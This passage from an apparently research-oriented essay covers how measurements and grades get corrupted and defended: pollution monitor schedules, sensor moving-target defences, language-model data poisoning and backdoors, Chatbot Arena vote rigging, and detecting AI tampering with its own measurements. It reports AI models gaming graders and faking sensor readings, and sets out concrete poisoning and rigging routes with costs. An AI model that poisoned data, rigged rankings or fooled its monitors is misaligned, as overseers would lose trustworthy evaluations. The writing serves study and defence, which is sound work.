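A county monitored one day in six can look clean all year by cutting pollution on about 61 days. Under daily monitoring, it would have to cut pollution on all 365. Persistent measuring is most useful against this kind of faking, because keeping it up eventually means doing the work. Measuring twice as often may prevent most of it. Around sites that ran one day in three, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% between pollution on monitored and unmonitored days, too small to distinguish from chance, although the gap was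 still significant at sites far from any daily monitor.

A later official review, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), compared pollution when monitors were online and offline and found larger differences. Paul Bergstrand told Federal News Network, in *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), that fine particles increased during offline periods by an average of 4% for daily monitors and 9% for those that ran one day in three. These figures don't necessarily contradict Zou's. A daily monitor has no scheduled days off, so its gaps are presumably breakdowns and maintenance, and a wildfire could both dirty the air and knock out a monitor. According to Oil & Gas Watch, the inspector general said the results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site".

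Some gaps look less accidental. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tend to stop sampling when local governments have forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less on days with a pollution alert. They found clusters of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas, among more than 1,300 monitors across the country.

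A grader can remove the reward for switching off a monitor. In an interview with Resources, Zou described how the Acid Rain Program, which covers sulphur dioxide from American power plants, does this. If a plant's data falls below the required level of completeness, the EPA fills the gaps with the plant's recent maximum. The plant then gains nothing by turning off its monitor on a bad day, and Zou says very little data goes missing.

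### Checks that a faker can't predict

The EPA could also keep the same number of monitoring days and hide the dates. If each day had an independent one-in-six chance of being monitored, a county wouldn't know which days to clean up and couldn't bias the average. A lie that any single check would expose could last forever under a published calendar, but with random monitoring its chance of lasting thirty days would be $(5/6)^{30}$, or about 0.4%.

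Zou sees two practical obstacles to random monitoring dates. Technicians have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory, which is hard to organise at short notice. The EPA could instead draw up the random dates at the start of the year, but local governments would need to know them, and they have a reason to cheat because they share the penalty for bad readings.

Control engineers have also varied the machine, as well as the timing of checks. In an oven that loses a tenth of its excess heat each minute, a false addition to the readings goes unnoticed if it shrinks at the same rate. Suppose the owner fits a vent that switches the loss between a tenth and a fifth in a secret random order. While the oven is losing a fifth, an attacker would have to add 5, then 4, then 3.2 °C to stay hidden. An attacker who guesses a tenth adds 5, 4.5 and 4.05 °C instead, which produces readings the oven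 could not give as it cools. The chance of guessing ten settings in a row is about one in a thousand.

*A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2016) gives the general version. The settings should have no natural rate of growth or decay in common, and the defender should hold each one for more than $2n$ time steps, where $n$ is the number of quantities in the system's state, so that the mismatch has time to appear. Under these conditions, if the attacker keeps falsifying a sensor indefinitely, even with pauses, the defender will identify that sensor with probability 1.

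Secrecy can also reduce the number of sensors a system needs. Correcting $q$ corrupt sensors usually requires that the system could do without any $2q$ of its sensors. If its dynamics change secretly, being able to do without any $q$ is enough.

In Weerakkody and Sinopoli's model, the attacker may know every possible setting and how likely each one is, but not their order, the commands sent to the machine, or the true readings. The true readings must stay hidden because an attacker who saw them could multiply the oven's excess heat by 1.2 and get a false history that cools at the right rate whatever the vent does. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who lies for a while and then stops. In the oven example, an attacker who needs to fool the owner during only one setting has an even chance of guessing it.

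Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, allow for an attacker who can read and alter every sensor. One of their designs attaches a second system, such as a circuit with variable resistors, to the main machine and keeps changing the second system's properties at random. Anything the attacker does to the main machine also disturbs the circuit. The attacker can overwrite the circuit's readings too, but doesn't know what they should be. This still relies on one secret, the seed from which a program generates the random sequence. An attacker who steals the seed once can keep faking the readings with little further effort. Griffioen and colleagues tested their designs in simulation, and they warn that an attacker can learn a setting more easily the longer it stays in place.

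Random settings can also trigger tampering that is otherwise inactive. Arms inspectors use radiation detectors to check that a country hasn't secretly removed nuclear material, and the country may get a chance to alter the detector first. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, wrote malicious code that ran only on Sundays. It had a 50% chance of counting each gamma ray twice, so that the country could remove some of the material without lowering the count.

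To expose it, Li and colleagues took 100 thirty-second measurements with each of three detectors, randomly setting the gain, the pulse width and the date on the computer's clock. The code ran whenever the false date was a Sunday. They compared the results with those of an unaltered detector, or "golden copy", under the same settings. The two detectors differed even without tampering, but at any given pulse width the falsified measurements were clearly different from the genuine ones. The method worked even when the detectors came from different manufacturers.

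The method assumes that the host can't alter the golden copy and that the hidden code can't distinguish a test from a real inspection, for example by getting the true date from another source. It also depends on the false dates being likely to trigger the code. With 100 random dates, code that runs every Sunday would almost certainly be triggered, but code that runs for only one hour a week would not run in about 55% of tests. Li and colleagues drew their false dates from the previous seven days, so code set for a particular day next month would never have run. They also tried only one kind of attack, a fairly large one, and picked out the anomalies by eye.

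### Evidence that arrives after the grade

Many faked measurements need to hold up only until grading. The price of Bitcoin began to recover seconds after the contract settled, but the manipulators kept their winnings, and another year of measuring would not have changed that. Measuring after the grade raises the corruption cost only if the grader can still act on the results.

A long record can also be a weakness, because old readings can be altered for as long as the grade depends on them. If a year of temperatures sits in one archive, somebody who breaks in on the last day can change all 365 days at once, without having to keep faking readings throughout the year. The grader can guard against this by sending outsiders a copy of the readings each day, or a hash if the readings are private, so that any later edit would fail to match. This doesn't help if somebody falsifies the readings before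 the copies go out.

Waiting for better evidence slows learning. Suppose a coding agent's repair passes a test today, but it takes a month of users' crash reports to show whether the bug is gone. A trainer who waits for the reports before each update can make about twelve successive updates a year, compared with 365 using a daily test. Running thousands of tasks at once provides plenty of examples, but they all come from last month's version of the agent. The program is also more likely to change in other ways over a month, which makes it harder to tell which repair stopped the crashes.

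A grader can give a quick grade first and a more reliable one later, holding back some of the payment until the second. Suppose a job pays €10,000 and a late inspection catches 60% of fakes. If the contractor has already disappeared with all the money, the inspection deters nothing. If the grader holds back half until the inspection, a contractor who fakes the work can expect to get €7,000 on average. If the grader holds back everything, that falls to €4,000. Honest contractors also have to wait for their money, and some may refuse the job.

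A trainer can't hold back part of an update in the same way, but can save a copy of the model before each round. If the crash reports expose a fake, the trainer can return to the saved copy and train again with the corrected grade. That wastes the training done since and doesn't undo anything the model did for its users in the meantime. The trainer could also use the reports to improve the daily test, which would make similar fakes easier to catch.

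Later evidence can correct a grade only if the ground truth leaves a trace that the faker couldn't tamper with. A stolen diamond is still missing a month later, so its owner can discover the theft by visiting the vault, unless the AI guarding it has also corrupted whatever the owner uses to investigate. But nobody can go back and measure the air temperature on a past evening, so a grader who doubts one thermometer has to rely on what other instruments recorded at the time.

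Late evidence of tampering may justify cancelling a grade without showing what the correct grade was. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version of the radiation test, which compared a detector only with its own earlier results. An inspector who thought of a new test after the detector had left the laboratory therefore had nothing trustworthy to compare it with. The golden copy provides that comparison, so an inspector can still discover that somebody altered a detector, but it doesn't recover the true reading. For that, the inspector would have to measure the material again, if it is still there. The comparison would also miss tampering code that had already deleted itself.

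Local officials couldn't tamper with Zou's satellite evidence, and it covers unmonitored days as far back as 2001. But it has a similar limit, because wind carries pollution between counties and the estimates for individual counties are noisy. It is a much better reason to change the monitoring schedule than to change any one county's grade.

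## Whether a larger dataset is harder to corrupt

A year of readings is also a much bigger dataset than a day of them. Whether a few false entries matter in a dataset that large depends on what people later use the data to answer. People tend to expect size to protect a grade because the false entries make up a smaller share of the data. For example, 250 false documents added to 1,000 honest ones make up a fifth of the collection, but they seem too few to matter among a billion.

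### When dilution works

Suppose 1,000 people have answered a yes-or-no question and 60% of them were right. An attacker who wants the wrong answer to win must add more than 200 false answers. If a million people answer and 60% are right again, the attacker needs more than 200,000. With $m$ honest answers, of which a share $p$ are right, the attacker needs more than

$$m(2p-1)$$

false ones, so the number grows in step with the dataset. An average behaves similarly if every entry has a lower and an upper limit.

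A larger dataset also dilutes poisoning that makes a language model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. The relative rise was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$. A fixed amount of bad text is a smaller share of a larger dataset, so it does less harm.

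The exponent $a$ determines how much the harm falls as clean text is added. Simple theory gives $a = 2$, because a small change to a well-trained model hardly affects its errors at first. Ten times as much clean text would then cut the harm about a hundredfold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with training time and model size. In the mathematical model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, the exponent can be as low as one half when the data contain enough rare, extreme examples. Ten times as much clean text would then cut the harm only to about a third of its original level.

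Dilution can defeat even an attacker who knows which question somebody will ask. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) cites a 2021 theorem by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, which says that a program can still learn from the poisoned data whatever it could learn from clean data if the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. But the theorem assumes that the question comes from the same source as the clean data, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks a question unlike any in that data.

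### 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether diluting poisoned documents in more training text protects language models from backdoors. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

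The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model, when it was trained on its standard amount of text. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times as large for the smallest model.

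At a fixed model size, a fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on the attack. Souly and colleagues tested this by training the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text. They were addressing the objection that larger models learn from fewer examples, which might hide a real benefit from dilution.

They then resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, although the attack needed more of them when they were concentrated in the same training steps.

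The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service.

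Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, but three cases were too few to establish a pattern. The experiments also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Gibberish and a change of language are easy behaviours to learn, so the figure of 250 poisoned examples doesn't generalise to every way of corrupting a model.

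### Why the rest of the data doesn't help

A model trained on a billion pages of honest text can't learn from them what to do after a phrase that none of them contains. If poisoned documents contain that phrase, no honest page contradicts them, however many honest pages there are. In an invented example, a phrase occurs in one honest document in a million, and an attacker adds 250 false documents containing it.

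| Honest documents | Honest documents with the phrase | False share of all documents with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 20% |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 0.25% |

Dilution works here because honest uses of the phrase increase with the dataset. If the attacker picked a phrase that no honest document uses, the last column would be 100% in every row. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers, where false examples dominate more easily in regions with little honest data. For the same reason, the density of weather stations near an airport matters more than their number nationwide.

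When a backdoor's trigger is rare, honest data seldom contradicts the backdoor, and tests seldom reveal it. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which concerns programs that classify molecules, shows that a backdoor raises the error rate on honest data by at most the chance that an honest example contains the trigger and has a correct answer different from the one the backdoor produces. If one honest question in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including such a question.

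The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer a question, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $N$. Suppose one clean example in 1,000 bears on the question and the learner needs to see one of them. Then $n$ is about 1,000, and a dataset of a million can tolerate about 1,000 poisoned examples, which is also the number of clean examples that bear on the question. If relevant examples are rarer, $n$ is larger and the limit is lower.

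None of this explains why 100 documents failed even when nothing contradicted them. A model apparently has to see a behaviour some minimum number of times to learn it. An attacker therefore needs enough documents to reach that minimum and to outweigh any honest data on the same point, and only the amount of honest data can grow with the dataset.

### When clean data help the attacker

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael,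 and none if it didn't.

Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training mostly links the hidden German influence to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the influence, so only the name can account for it. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect, and unrelated clean data weakened it.

A similar experiment trained a model on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, with an instruction telling it to do so. When tested with that instruction on unrelated questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time if the training set had no clean examples, and 15.7% of the time if a set of the same size was four-fifths clean. An inspector who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it separately could therefore mistake it for harmless. The attacker still needs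 a minimum number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones there are.

### Harder behaviours and ordinary opinions

*SilentCall* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning test with an agent that learned to make hidden calls to software tools. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, it also depended on the training run's random seed.

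Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried the still harder task of making an agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer by poisoning only the first stage of training. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used the weaker kind of trigger, the figure was 1.4% in a single run.

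So the attack barely worked, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The result is still worrying, because an attacker may need only one success and the poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. But all the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

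Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used no trigger. They added text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how much more often the model preferred statements favouring that company. They set the amount of poison as a share of the training tokens. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be estimated from that share and the model's size.

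| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |

Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the shift depended far more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data. This fits poorly with the explanation that honest data was missing, since many web pages discuss Boeing and Airbus. Perhaps few honest pages compare the two as directly as the test questions did, or the larger model learned more from each example. Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the shift in the larger model.

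Correcting a false fact may not undo all its effects. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that truthful training could restore a model's correct answer to a question without restoring the decisions that depended on it. False entries that agree with one another are also harder to dilute than scattered mistakes. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on contradictory data did not filter out the false data when it followed one coherent rule. This held in all the main experiments, whatever the model's size.

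### Getting false documents into the dataset

If a larger dataset is no harder to backdoor, most of the difficulty lies in getting the poisoned documents in. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone can buy an expired domain name and change the pictures at its addresses. An attacker could control a modest fraction of a popular dataset for the price of some of these domain names. Souly and colleagues also cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

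Graf and colleagues have since estimated how many false comments on ordinary websites would reach a training set. About 3.4% of crawled pages have comments, 71.9% of comments survive when a program extracts the text, and 5.5% of those pass the quality filters. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so 250 poisoned documents would require attempts on about 190,000 pages. They simulated this without posting anything on real sites. They also used one openly published set of filters, so a commercial developer's figure could be quite different.

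Better filters help in a way that more data does not, because if a developer cuts the share of poisoned pages that survive filtering to a tenth, the attacker has to try ten times as many pages. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, treating pages with open comment forms as less trustworthy, and looking for text that appears between two visits to a page. Some developers also have an AI rewrite pages before training on them. In tests, rewriting removed poison that produces gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because nobody can guarantee clean data.

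### Votes on AI models

False entries can also corrupt the data that people use for grading. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It then finds the scores $\theta$ that best fit all the votes under the formula

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's anonymous answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then used about 1.7 million real votes to simulate how many false votes would move a model up the leaderboard.

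| Move | False votes | Comparisons the attacker must request |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker who votes only when the chosen model appears must request far more comparisons than they vote on, because that model seldom appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method that also uses votes on other models, which works because all the scores are calculated together. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank, and adding 100,000 honest votes lowered the rigged model by only about one place.

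This happens because only a small share of the votes involve the rigged model. If comparisons are spread evenly among 129 models, each model appears in about one in 65 comparisons. The rigged model would then be in about 1,550 of the 100,000 honest votes and about 26,000 of the original 1.7 million.

A ranking is even easier to change when the lead is narrow. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. Removing two votes was enough in a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477. MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, had only 3,355 votes, but changing its winner took 92 deletions. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the winner, so these figures apply to someone who can edit the archive and knows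 which votes to delete.

The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark with an answer key. Suppose two systems get 400 and 398 of 500 yes-or-no questions right. If an attacker reverses the answers to two questions that only the leader got right, the systems swap places. With 5,000 questions and the same percentages, the attacker would need to reverse 11. The larger benchmark is safer, but 11 altered answers among 5,000 would be easy to overlook.

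### What login, rate limits and anomaly checks add

Login and rate limits don't change how many false votes an attacker needs, but they make each one more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the total cost as

$$D + \lceil N/a \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}},$$

where $D$ is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the model, $N$ is the number of actions and $a$ is the number that the site allows per account. With no defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for $D$.

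Moving a model from second to first takes 45,000 comparisons. If an account costs $1 and allows 100 comparisons (both invented figures), the attacker needs 450 accounts and the total cost only doubles, to $890. If the site ignored previously used prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per action, or roughly $99,000 here. A company promoting its own model could avoid much of this cost by hiding a recognisable pattern in the model's answers.

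Anomaly checks flag voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. They caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite was absent, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking instead. A site can expose the second group by publishing slightly altered rankings, but this misinforms everyone else. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the expected result, their strongest attacks still raised the favourite six or seven places at the filter's strictest setting, compared with nine or ten at the loosest.

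In January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding login and further checks. Its operators knew of no attempt to rig the ranking at the time.

### What size protects

A larger dataset protects an answer when the number of honest entries on that question grows with the dataset and those entries clearly favour one side. A poll split 60 to 40 meets both conditions, and so, roughly, does a language model's general command of English. Size doesn't protect a model's response to a phrase that honest writers never use, because more honest text adds no examples of the phrase. Nor does it protect the ranking of two nearly equal models, because honest entries barely favour either one.

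Many ordinary questions are less protected than a dataset's size suggests, because few of its pages address them. A collection of a billion pages may contain ten about the mayor of a small town. An attacker might need a few hundred false pages to teach a model a false story about the mayor, but the rest of the collection would do little to contradict it. A grader checking claims about the mayor would gain more from the town's own records than from another billion pages.

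## Whether tampering that fools every reading can still be recognised

Records like the town's help a grader only if nobody has altered them too. If every camera, log and audit wrongly shows that a job was done, comparing them can't expose the error. But if an AI system planned the actions or predicted the readings, its internal calculations may differ when the readings are fake. A grader who could inspect those calculations might recognise the fake without another sensor.

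### Real and fake positives

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested this hope experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements of a single outcome. In the trusted set, people understand the situations well enough to be sure that the measurements match the ground truth. In the untrusted set they don't, and some measurements may be false. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't.

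The two sets are modelled on a plausible way of training an AI. The AI first copies human demonstrations, which people can follow. Reinforcement learning then changes its behaviour, perhaps until nobody can tell how it gets its good readings.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements in both sets. The task is to turn this predictor into a detector that scores real positives higher than fake ones, without using true labels from the untrusted set. Roger and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For an upper bound, they also trained detectors on the true labels, which a real grader wouldn't have.

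### The code vault and three other datasets

The simplest dataset is a software version of ARC's diamond. A short Python program creates a list, the vault, containing an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few actions. At the end, the program measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the contents.

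In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass, leaving the diamond. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the other two measuring functions to always give a positive result, and then the robber takes the diamond. All three measurements are positive in both cases.

Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates for these actions, 29 of which can't lead to a successful fake. The trusted examples use only those 29. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

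| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How fakes arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code vault | the diamond is still in the list | shine, hardness, printed contents | the code adds decoys or rewrites the measuring functions |
| Stories | an AI makes a required profit | an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions | the AI in the story deceives the auditor |
| Text properties | a text meets a certain condition, which triggers three edits | whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | other conditions trigger similar edits |
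| Functions | a short program is correct | 5 to 10 tests | a wrong program passes all its tests |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and also assessed what the auditor would find and whether the profit was real, so the "ground truth" there is GPT-4's assessment of a fictional plan. The functions dataset is closest to a problem programmers already have. One function is supposed to add two numbers but returns twice the first, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The tests in that example are too weak to catch the error, and nobody has corrupted anything.

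### Looking inside the predictor

The obvious method is to train a detector on the trusted set to recognise the diamond. But the diamond and positive measurements always occur together in that set, so the detector might learn to recognise positive measurements instead. Another simple method is to check whether the predictor is more confident about real positives than about fake ones.

Most of the better methods use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the predictor's activations (the numbers the predictor computes on the way to its answer). In "probing for evidence of tampering", Roger and colleagues train the probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements conflict, then apply it to examples where every measurement is positive. If the probe has learned to recognise tampering from the activations, it should pick out the ones with faked measurements.

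A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real successes. For a third kind of probe, Roger and colleagues removed from the activations the direction that distinguishes positive from negative measurements, so the probe has to use other information. They also tried exclusion fine-tuning, which retrains the whole predictor but never trains its overall prediction on untrusted positives, because those might be fake.

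### How well the detectors worked

On the code vault, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe scored 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe the gap to the ceiling as almost closed in their discussion but as large when reporting their results.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would reject many real successes if it had to catch nearly all the fakes. Roger and colleagues modelled the scores as two overlapping bell curves and chose a threshold that let through only 3.8% of the fakes. If the curves were equally wide, a detector with that AUROC would have to reject about 38% of the real successes to be that strict. A grader might accept this for training data, where losing good examples does little harm, but a contractor whose pay depended on it would not.

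The other datasets were harder. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but fell well short of the nearly perfect ceiling, and probes trained only on the trusted set tended to score the fakes higher than the real successes. On the text properties, two of the probes beat chance and the simple methods but also fell short of the ceiling. On the functions, nothing beat the simple methods. The predictor was already poor on that dataset, scoring only 0.80 on whether a function would pass all its tests.

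Even the vault results benefited from two choices Roger and colleagues made. They used true labels to select which methods to feature, and they left out of the test set any case where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. Such cases made up half of the data they generated, and a grader would encounter them wherever an AI tampers with a sensor as a precaution and then does the job anyway.

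Replacing the code's keywords and common words with random letters hardly changed the detectors' scores, so the detectors were probably picking up patterns in the templates more than the model's understanding of Python. But they worked about as well on kinds of action absent from training, so they had not simply memorised a list of tricks.

### What botched tampering leaves behind

Roger and colleagues think tampering should be easier to detect than most things an AI might know and not reveal, because tampering can partly succeed. When it does, the readings conflict, whereas an honest failure tends to make them all bad. For example, if an AI guards a diamond honestly but badly, the diamond disappears and every camera shows an empty pedestal. If it fakes the footage badly, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty room. A grader can spot these conflicts without understanding the AI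 and use them as examples to train a detector.

Tampering that fools every reading might still be recognised by the reason the readings agree. Cameras can agree because they are all filming the same diamond or because the AI has made them match, and an accurate predictor might compute these two kinds of agreement differently. Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to exploit this difference, but it did well only on the vault.

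The results fit the argument about conflicts fairly well. Conflicting measurements are strong evidence of tampering in the vault and the stories, but not in the functions dataset, where a function with an honest mistake can easily pass three tests and fail two. However, conflicts also often arise by chance in the text dataset, and the probe still helped there. The four datasets differ in many other ways, so they can't settle whether the argument is right.

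If a detector learns from conflicts, more sensors should help by producing more of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has the same independent chance of fooling each sensor.

| Chance of fooling each sensor | Sensors | All fooled | Readings conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 51% | 48% |
| 80% | 10 | 11% | 89% |
| 99% | 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

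Extra sensors help a lot in this model, even against an AI that fools each one 99% of the time. But the model assumes the AI has to fool them separately. If the AI edits one archive that holds all the readings, either they all change or none do, so even a thousand sensors would produce no conflicting readings to learn from.

Sensors also disagree by accident. If each has a 1% chance of a false reading, about 3% of honest jobs will show a conflict when there are three sensors, and 63% will when there are a hundred. A probe trained on those conflicts would mostly learn to recognise broken sensors. Tampering by someone else can also cause conflicts. If a robber attacks ten cameras and the AI defends eight, the readings conflict even though the AI was doing its job. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle this case.

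Their experiments provide little evidence on whether more sensors help in practice. Three of the datasets have three measurements each. The functions dataset has between five and ten and is the only one where the new methods failed, though probably not because it has more measurements.

One commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the research, doubts that anyone can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks with concrete short-term results, such as running a power plant. They concede the approach could fail for alignment research if people can recognise a finished solution but can't judge the steps towards it.

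### When the fakes are perfect

Training gradually removes the evidence that conflicting readings provide, because it discourages tampering that leaves conflicts and keeps tampering that reliably fools every sensor. If tampering fools each sensor 99.99% of the time, only about ten of 10,000 faked sets of ten readings would contain a conflict.

Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to get more examples of tampering. People could tamper with some of the sensors, which should be possible even when fooling all of them is too hard. Developers could also train a copy of the AI with a smaller penalty for conflicting readings, preferably somewhere its tampering can do little damage, and collect its botched attempts. It's unclear whether either kind of example would resemble the original AI's tampering. For example, a probe trained on people looping old footage may not recognise when an AI has replaced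 the diamond with a copy.

A perfect fake could still leave a trace inside the predictor. The predictor may have to compute whether the tampering will succeed before it can predict that all ten cameras will show a diamond, and so may have to represent the possibility that the tampering fails. Roger and colleagues hope for something like this, but they aren't sure the idea is coherent.

Another approach needs no examples of tampering. The grader studies how a model produces its outputs in trusted cases and flags any case where the model seems to work differently. The Alignment Research Center calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. If its conjecture that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart is true, even perfect fakes are detectable in principle. Researchers have mostly tested much cruder methods, on models with deliberately planted unusual behaviour.

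### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when a name like Alice appears in the question and use an unreliable rule when a name like Bob appears. *MAD research update* reports that the group's early detectors scored 0.95 on average, but a detector could get a perfect score on that test just by identifying which name was present.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names of each kind. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names they hadn't seen. On Mistral 7B, the best detector that used the unlabelled test questions as a batch averaged 0.94, and the best that judged each question on its own averaged 0.85.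 On Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable model, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76.

These averages hide large differences between subjects. The next table gives the average over all the detectors.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| city populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| the sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

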